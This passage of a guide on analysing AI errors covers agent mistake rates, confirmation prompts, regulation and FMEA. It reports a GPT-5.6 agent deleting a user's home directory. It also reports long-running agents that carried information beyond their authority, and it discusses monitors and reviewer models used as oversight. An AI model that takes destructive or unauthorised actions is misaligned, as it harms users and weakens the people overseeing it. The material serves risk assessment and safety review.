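| A mistake that was partly irreversible or possibly severe | 5 | 1.6% to 11% |

Someone who gave the agent ten tasks a week would see a mistake of the last kind about once every two weeks. The interval runs from about one a week to one every six weeks. OpenAI also had to guess what people would use the agent for. If users sent more emails and made fewer purchases than it expected, the rates would change even if the model stayed the same.

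The five worst mistakes were an email to the wrong recipient, two cases in which the agent removed labels from many emails at once, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order. OpenAI groups these together, but "irreversible" and "severe" are separate properties. Nobody can take back a delivered meal, yet the harm is usually small. The user can correct the reminder in seconds, but only if she notices the date before the dose is due, and missing a dose of some drugs is dangerous.

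An action is therefore reversible only if somebody notices the mistake, the system has kept what it needs to restore the earlier state, and the mistake is corrected before anyone relies on the result. The agent can restore labels it removed if it logged which emails it changed. Without a log, the user has to sort the emails again by hand.

The Decoder reports a much worse error from real use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases after they had given it full access to their computers without the usual isolation. The model wiped the user's entire home directory while trying to change a setting for a temporary folder. OpenAI called it an honest mistake and said it happened extremely rarely. A company considering the agent can't calculate an error rate from "a handful" without knowing the total number of uses. It can still make the error recoverable by limiting the agent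 to one folder and keeping a copy of the files where the agent can't reach it.

### What a confirmation prompt is worth

OpenAI's main safeguard for Operator was having the agent ask the user before it finished an action with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. On 607 test tasks, the agent asked, on average, in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI says these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

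That figure is plausible only if users catch nearly every mistake they are asked to approve:

share of risk removed = share of risky actions with a prompt × share of mistakes that users catch when prompted

If the agent prompts users before 92% of risky actions, they would have to catch 98% of the mistakes in those actions to catch 90% of all such mistakes. The table assumes 10,000 tasks and the 5% rate from the test, which gives 500 mistakes that are hard to reverse or possibly severe.

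| Mistakes that users catch when prompted | Risk removed | Mistakes that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 40 |
| 50% | 46% | 270 |
| 30% | 28% | 362 |

The 50% catch rate is a guess, but a reasonable one, since experts in the experiment with teaching videos objected to only 44% of the planted errors even though they knew that the AI could be wrong. In the residual-harm formula, a team should enter the product of the two shares as detectability, because entering 92% would count every question as a correction. The rate of original mistakes is also uncertain. At a catch rate of 50%, its interval of 1.6% to 11% means that between about 90 and 610 mistakes could take effect.

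Most prompts will also ask the user to approve something correct. If each task produces one prompt and 5% of tasks contain a dangerous mistake, the user sees about 19 correct actions for every wrong one. As with long runs of correct drafts, this makes the wrong one easier to miss.

The wording of a confirmation prompt also matters. In one of the card's examples, the agent says it has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them. The user can't check the selection from that message alone. A better prompt would give the number of emails and the first few subject lines. Before sending an email, the agent could show the recipient's full address next to the user's original request. A team can compare wordings in a seeded-error test with wrong recipients, dates and amounts.

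OpenAI added two other safeguards. The agent was meant to refuse some tasks, such as bank transfers, and did so in 94% of the relevant test cases. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. This makes it likely that someone is present, but they may not be reading the page. None of these measures makes a completed action easier to undo. A ten-minute delay before emails go out would do that, even when the agent fails to ask first.

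### From Operator to GPT-6

OpenAI kept reporting how often its agents asked for confirmation:

| Agent | Result when first published | Result in the July 2025 card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o (January 2025) | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 (May 2025) | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 91.0% |

In the May update, OpenAI (2025) presented the rise from 92% to 94% as an improvement and added that the agent now asked before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives lower figures for both Operator models, which suggests that the measurement had changed. Comparing the update's 94% with the newer agent's 91.0% on the card would make the newer agent look clearly worse, but the gap between the agents on the card is about one point. OpenAI also considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were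 errors in the evaluation.

The July card's most useful addition is a separate result for critical actions, because an average across all actions would hide a weakness there. The agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and changes to permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. In another test, the agent passed all eight tasks with a high risk of sharing private data by mistake. Eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, so this result justifies much less confidence than the others. All these tests measured whether the agent asked, so they don't show whether a person would have noticed the mistake.

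By September 2026 OpenAI was testing the agents in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. It counted bad outcomes with and without a confirmation policy, which told the agents when to stop and ask.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
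| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use and are better suited to comparing safeguards. The policy removed 57% of Sol's bad outcomes but only 12% of Astra's, both far below the 90% that OpenAI gave for Operator. Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it, which supports the general advice to improve the system before adding a check.

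The policy worked best for purchases and hardly at all for Astra's disclosures of data. One likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious final step at which to ask. An agent that copies a private figure into a shared document may not recognise that it is disclosing anything, and would then have no reason to ask.

The rates will keep changing with each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and a team choosing an agent now should replace the Astra figures with results for the version it will use.

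### When nobody is there to confirm

A confirmation prompt works only if the user is at the screen. In late September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers, answer email and handle recurring work. Red-teamers, who try to make a system fail, tested cases that included users telling the agent never to ask for permission. Their first attempts exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and confirmations. OpenAI changed the policy and reports that this mitigated the problems in the scenarios it tested.

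On a harder set of office tasks, dots had a severe bad outcome in 0.84% of cases. This rate isn't comparable to the 3.0% for Astra in the table, because OpenAI selected different tasks and counted only severe outcomes.

Error rates for long-running agents also need to be measured over a series of tasks, rather than per task. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority changed without an announcement. None of the runs contained a severe breach, but moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve. If each task had carried the same independent risk, the rate would have risen only to about 14%. Chance may explain part of the difference, but a team shouldn't assume that a rate measured on single tasks will hold after a week of continuous work.

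Permissions can also change during a task. In 49 tests of such changes, dots behaved correctly in 45, including all 17 in which the user or system explicitly changed a permission. By the same calculation as for the clinic notes, 17 successes out of 17 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 16%.

When no person is available, a second model can approve or block an action. OpenAI tested such a reviewer on 30 altered records for each of six kinds of forbidden action. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission. Asking the user would help most in those cases, so the agent should hold them until the user returns if the task can wait. The samples are small for a safeguard that replaces a person. If a reviewer caught 27 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 73% to 98%.

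Checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence of ordinary steps. OpenAI paused access to another long-running model after failures during internal use, and restored limited access only after adding a monitor that looks at the agent's whole course of action.

### An error register for the web agent

The occurrence figures below come from the 100 Operator tasks, so they are out of date and mainly show how wide the intervals are. The causes, pathways and responses are again suggestions. The table adds a row for reversibility to the usual form because reversibility determines how long the user has to catch the mistake.

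| | Email to the wrong person | Medication reminder on the wrong date | Labels removed from many emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Two contacts have similar names | The agent misreads "next Friday" | The agent selects every email instead of one group |
| Harm pathway | A stranger reads private information | The user relies on the reminder and misses a dose | The user can't find an email she needs |
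| Severity | High if the email contains medical or financial details | Can kill, depending on the drug | Usually lost time |
| Occurrence | 1 in 100 tasks (0.03% to 5%) | 1 in 100 tasks (0.03% to 5%) | 2 in 100 tasks (0.2% to 7%) |
| Reversible? | No, once it has gone | Yes, until the dose is due | Yes, if the agent keeps a log |
| Detectability | Agent asks in about 92% of cases; users' catch rate not measured | Same | Same |
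| Response | Show the full address; delay sending by ten minutes | Show the user's own words beside the date; refuse reminders for high-risk drugs | Log every change and offer one button to undo them all |

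## What laws and standards require, and how to judge a finished analysis

Neither register includes a measured share of errors that users catch, and most rules on AI systems wouldn't force a developer to add one. Laws and standards require developers to foresee errors, judge the possible harm and provide for human oversight. None of the laws and standards below sets a minimum share of errors that people must catch.

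### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in products that need an independent safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices. A tool that only drafts notes may fall outside both groups, but one that also recommends treatments could count as a medical device.

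The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use and to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce risks through design where it can, then add controls, and then inform and train users. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. The Act doesn't supply the thresholds. A provider that set a limit of 5% on the allergies its tool could omit would still have to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

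Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but doesn't require error rates by type. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

Article 14 covers detectability. It requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weak requirement given how many planted errors people accepted after warnings or training. But Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system complies with the Act's other technical rules, including those on oversight, so an authority could reasonably ask for evidence that overseers notice errors. Researchers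 are still working out how to test this, for instance in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited there. A hospital that buys a tool today should therefore ask for the error analysis in its contract.

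### US rules on decision software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device only if it meets the legal definition of one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from that definition, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January.

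*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists the conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This information helps a doctor judge the product in general, but to check a particular recommendation she also needs the facts about the patient that it is based on.

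The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. This makes sense, because a doctor with seconds to act can't review much. But Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The condition concerns what the software is intended to allow, not how often doctors catch its mistakes. A product can therefore avoid regulation as a device partly because doctors can check it, even if nobody has measured whether they do. The clinic-note tool makes no recommendations, so this condition would matter mainly if the developer added treatment suggestions. The exclusion doesn't cover recommendations made directly to patients.

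### ISO 14971 and NIST's framework

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) describes it and England's own standards as the key standards for risk management in health IT. The 2019 edition defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so it has no separate rating for detectability. When estimating the probability of harm, the manufacturer has to account for the chance that somebody notices the error. In the running example, the probability of harm from an omitted allergy is the omission rate multiplied by the share that doctors miss and the chance of a reaction, which gives 0.014% per consultation in which a patient mentions an allergy (0.02 × 0.7 × 0.01).

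The standard lets the manufacturer decide what risk is acceptable but requires evidence that each risk control works. If the manufacturer counts the doctor's review as a control, a seeded-error test is a natural way to provide that evidence.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it records the likelihood and size of each possible impact, tests the system in conditions similar to its intended setting, and assesses its arrangements for human oversight before deciding whether to go ahead. It also records risks that nobody can measure, and rows such as "deceptive alignment" would fit there. The framework sets no limits on error rates and requires no particular method,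 so a buyer can learn little about the quality of an analysis from a supplier's claim to follow it.

### England's clinical safety standards

England has one standard for manufacturers of health IT (DCB0129) and another for the organisations that use it (DCB0160). According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, while organisations that use the system must assess the risks of their own deployment. The supplier rules in NHS England's *Clinical Safety* require a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log (the nearest equivalent of an error register). These documents must be good enough for the buyer to make its own informed risk assessment.

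The current versions date from 2018. NHS England calls them mandatory on its consultation page, but the law only requires health and care bodies to "have regard to" them. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind care bodies and IT suppliers more strictly.

Those versions are on the way. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England acknowledges that the current standards don't adequately address the risks of newer technologies, including the "ambient voice" tools that write clinic notes. Its 11 focus groups also said that monitoring after installation needs strengthening. A clinic that follows the 2018 standards will have a hazard log and a named safety officer, but it will need to add the tests of omissions and catch rates itself.

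### Microsoft's company rule

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard v2, an internal rule released in June 2022, is more specific about error types than the laws above. For each intended use, a product team must describe the predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives, and how they would affect people. Microsoft recommends FMEA for this step. The team must also set release criteria for error types and for overall performance.

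The rule on human oversight requires the team to decide how to test whether people can carry out their oversight "in realistic conditions of system use", choose the measures, and run the test on a near-release version. A seeded-error test with doctors working at their normal pace would fit this well. To prepare for failures that nobody predicted, the team must also record how long it would take to switch off a feature or return to an earlier version everywhere.

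The main weakness is that the rule doesn't require the release to wait when the system fails a test of oversight. The team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap. Microsoft also sets the criteria and judges the results itself. It gives customers evidence about reliability, but the rule doesn't require it to share the oversight test results.

The impact assessment template that Microsoft (2022) published with the standard offers five descriptions of the human role. They range from systems where people only respond to alerts to systems where nothing takes effect until a person approves it, as with the clinic-note tool. A reviewer can see from the team's choice when somebody could catch an error, but the form has no field for how often people actually catch them.

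### What each organisation can know

Three organisations often share responsibility for one tool, and each lacks information that the others have. A model developer trains the language model, a product builder turns it into a tool for clinics, and a clinic deploys it.

| | Can measure | Can't know alone | Should pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model drops or invents facts in general tests; how versions differ | Which facts matter in a given product, and who reads the output | Known failures, test conditions, and notice of changes |
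| Product builder | Errors of the whole pipeline; catch rates in trial clinics | How the model was trained; how rushed each clinic's doctors are | Rates and catch rates by error type; uses it hasn't tested |
| Clinic | Its patients, workload, signing habits and later safeguards | Why an error happens; what other clinics have seen | Incidents, near misses, and changes in how staff use the tool |

A builder's figures may not hold at every clinic. Suppose the builder finds that its tool omits 2% of allergies and that doctors who sign the draft straight after the visit restore 57% of those, leaving 0.86% of allergies missing. At a clinic where a colleague signs three days later and restores only 20%, 1.6% would be missing. The builder can't see this difference from its own test, and the clinic can measure it only with drafts that contain planted errors. The builder should therefore supply a set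 of these with the product.

EU law requires some of this exchange. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers, including the model developer, about the information and technical access it needs. A company or hospital can become the provider of somebody else's system by putting its own name on it, modifying it substantially, or giving it a new high-risk purpose. For example, a hospital that adapts a general chatbot to rank emergency patients by urgency would become a provider, because Annex III lists emergency triage as a high-risk use.

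The original provider must then tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", a phrase that the Digital Omnibus added. But it has no obligations to the new provider if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The hospital could have all the duties of a provider with very little of the information it needs to meet them, so it should check for this restriction before it starts the project.

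A clinic that uses a high-risk system as intended has fewer duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system works. If the clinic has reason to think normal use presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

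### Do FMEA teams agree, and do they foresee the right failures?

Most of these rules rely on experts to foresee what could go wrong, but there is little evidence that they do this consistently. In one British study, two teams from the same NHS trust separately carried out an FMEA of how hospital staff use the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into five main steps, but according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, they reached different conclusions about the potential failures and their severity.

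In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) examined whether two analyses of these drugs were valid. Ward observations confirmed that the teams had mapped the process correctly. But other health professionals who read the results named failures the teams had missed. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure in the trust's incident database.

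Incident databases are incomplete, but in this case the teams missed a problem their colleagues were already reporting. They could have caught it by reading the database first.

Two teams can rate the same failure differently and both be right. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis* compared ratings of the same radiotherapy technique at two institutions. The rankings varied between professions and between institutions, and the differences between institutions often reflected how each one worked. If one clinic's pharmacist checks every prescription and another's doesn't, the same omitted allergy should get different ratings. A reviewer should ask for the reason behind a rating before treating a disagreement as an error.

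Lack of time also limits failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA). In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 topics over six months and completed analyses of 8. They dropped 7 because the participants lacked time, and in 3 cases the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary. Barber, Burnett, Parand and colleagues interviewed 21 staff who led medicines management in British hospitals and found that they considered FMEA structured but subjective. *Validation of the algorithmic prediction of failure modes*, which tests a leaner alternative, notes that FMEA lacks formal validation.

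This evidence comes from a few small studies of hospital procedures, and the two on antibiotics probably used the same pair of teams. The studies don't show how well FMEA works for AI, and neither does the agreement between reviewers in the Geneva study. The results are still enough to reject an analysis based on a single workshop.

A developer can estimate how many error types it has missed by having two teams look for them separately. If one team lists 30 error types, the other lists 24, and 12 appear on both lists, together they have found 42. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all error types, there are about 60 in total, and about 18 are on neither list. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same obvious errors. The teams must merge different descriptions of the same error before they count.

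After release, the developer can check again how well it predicted errors by saving a dated copy of the register and recording whether each new incident matches a row. If users report 20 error types in the first six months and 14 were in the register, the team foresaw 70% of the reported types. A regular audit of outputs can look for error types that nobody noticed.

### Questions for a reviewer

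A reviewer may be a hospital's safety officer, a regulator or a manager who has to approve the release. These questions follow the order of the work.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Who uses the output, when, and for what decision? | The intended use is "healthcare documentation", and nobody has considered the patient letter |
| What did the team compare the outputs with? | Only the transcript, so nobody could have found a misheard dose |
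| Where did the error types come from? | One workshop or a language model, and no expert has read any outputs |
| How does each error lead to harm? | The harm column reads "harm to patients" |
| Who rated severity, and on what assumption? | Developers lowered it because "the doctor would notice" |
| How many errors did the team count, and in how many cases? | A percentage without counts, or "0%" after 50 notes |
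| Who will notice each error, and how often? | "A human will review it", with no measured catch rate |
| What does the automatic monitor miss? | One overall accuracy figure, from a test in which half the outputs were wrong |
| Did the team test the checks together? | It multiplied the miss rates of two models that read the same transcript |
| When did the team set the release limits? | After it had seen the results |
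| Who can stop the system, and how quickly? | Nobody has a name, a telephone number or a tested procedure |
| Which version did the team test? | The model or prompt has changed since |

The claim that "a human will review it" needs the closest questioning, because it is easy to write and the whole safety argument often depends on it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, observes that organisations often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends asking for the reviewer's name, her authority to decide, what triggers her intervention, how she passes a problem on, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This evidence shows that somebody is responsible, but whoever judges the analysis still needs a test to know whether that person catches errors.

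If the analysis gives no catch rate, the reviewer can assume it is zero and see whether the decision changes. With a limit of 1% missing allergies, a tool that omits 0.5% would pass even if doctors caught nothing. A tool that omits 2% would pass only if doctors restored more than half of the missing allergies, so somebody has to measure the catch rate before that tool is released.

The reviewer should also look at some evidence directly. She can pick one dangerous row and ask for the outputs, labels and test records behind each figure. She can then have an expert who hasn't seen the register check 30 recent outputs against their sources. If the register lacks an error type that affects 10% of outputs, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will contain it (1 − 0.9³⁰). A check like this can expose a poor register in a day or two, but it can't show that a register is complete.

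A register that rates every remaining risk as acceptable is also suspicious. The reviewer should ask what the team changed or gave up because of the analysis. If the answer is nothing, the team may have written the analysis after deciding to release the system.

### When to repeat the analysis

After a change to the model, the tool or the clinic, the team needs to repeat only the parts of the analysis that the change affects.

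| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or transcription software | Reading of outputs, error rates, seeded-error tests and monitor thresholds |
| New patient group, language or type of visit | Error rates for that group, and a search for new error types |
| New reader or use of the output, such as a letter to patients | Harm pathways, severity and detectability |
| Less time for review, or signing by a colleague | Detectability |
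| Removal of a later safeguard, such as the pharmacist's check | The estimate of harm |
| Update to the patient-record software | The steps where data moves between systems |
| An incident that no row covers | A new row, and a search for similar errors that the team missed |

The legal triggers are narrower. Under EU law, they are a company's "substantial modification" of a system or, for older systems, a significant change in design. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, notes that AI systems change frequently and that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until those appear, a provider can't be sure whether replacing the underlying model counts. It can reduce the uncertainty by describing planned changes in the original assessment, which Article 13 allows for. But if a clinic halves the time doctors have to read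 drafts, they may catch far fewer errors even though the software hasn't changed.

Microsoft requires its teams to review the impact assessment at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. A yearly review is a sensible minimum, because doctors may become less careful even if nothing else changes, but it is not often enough for a product whose supplier updates the model every few weeks.

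Some suppliers change a model without changing its name. The contract should require notice of these changes, and the clinic or builder can also run a fixed set of test recordings through the tool every week. If allergies that used to appear in the drafts start to go missing, the team should return to the last approved version, if it can, or stop using the tool until it has repeated the tests.
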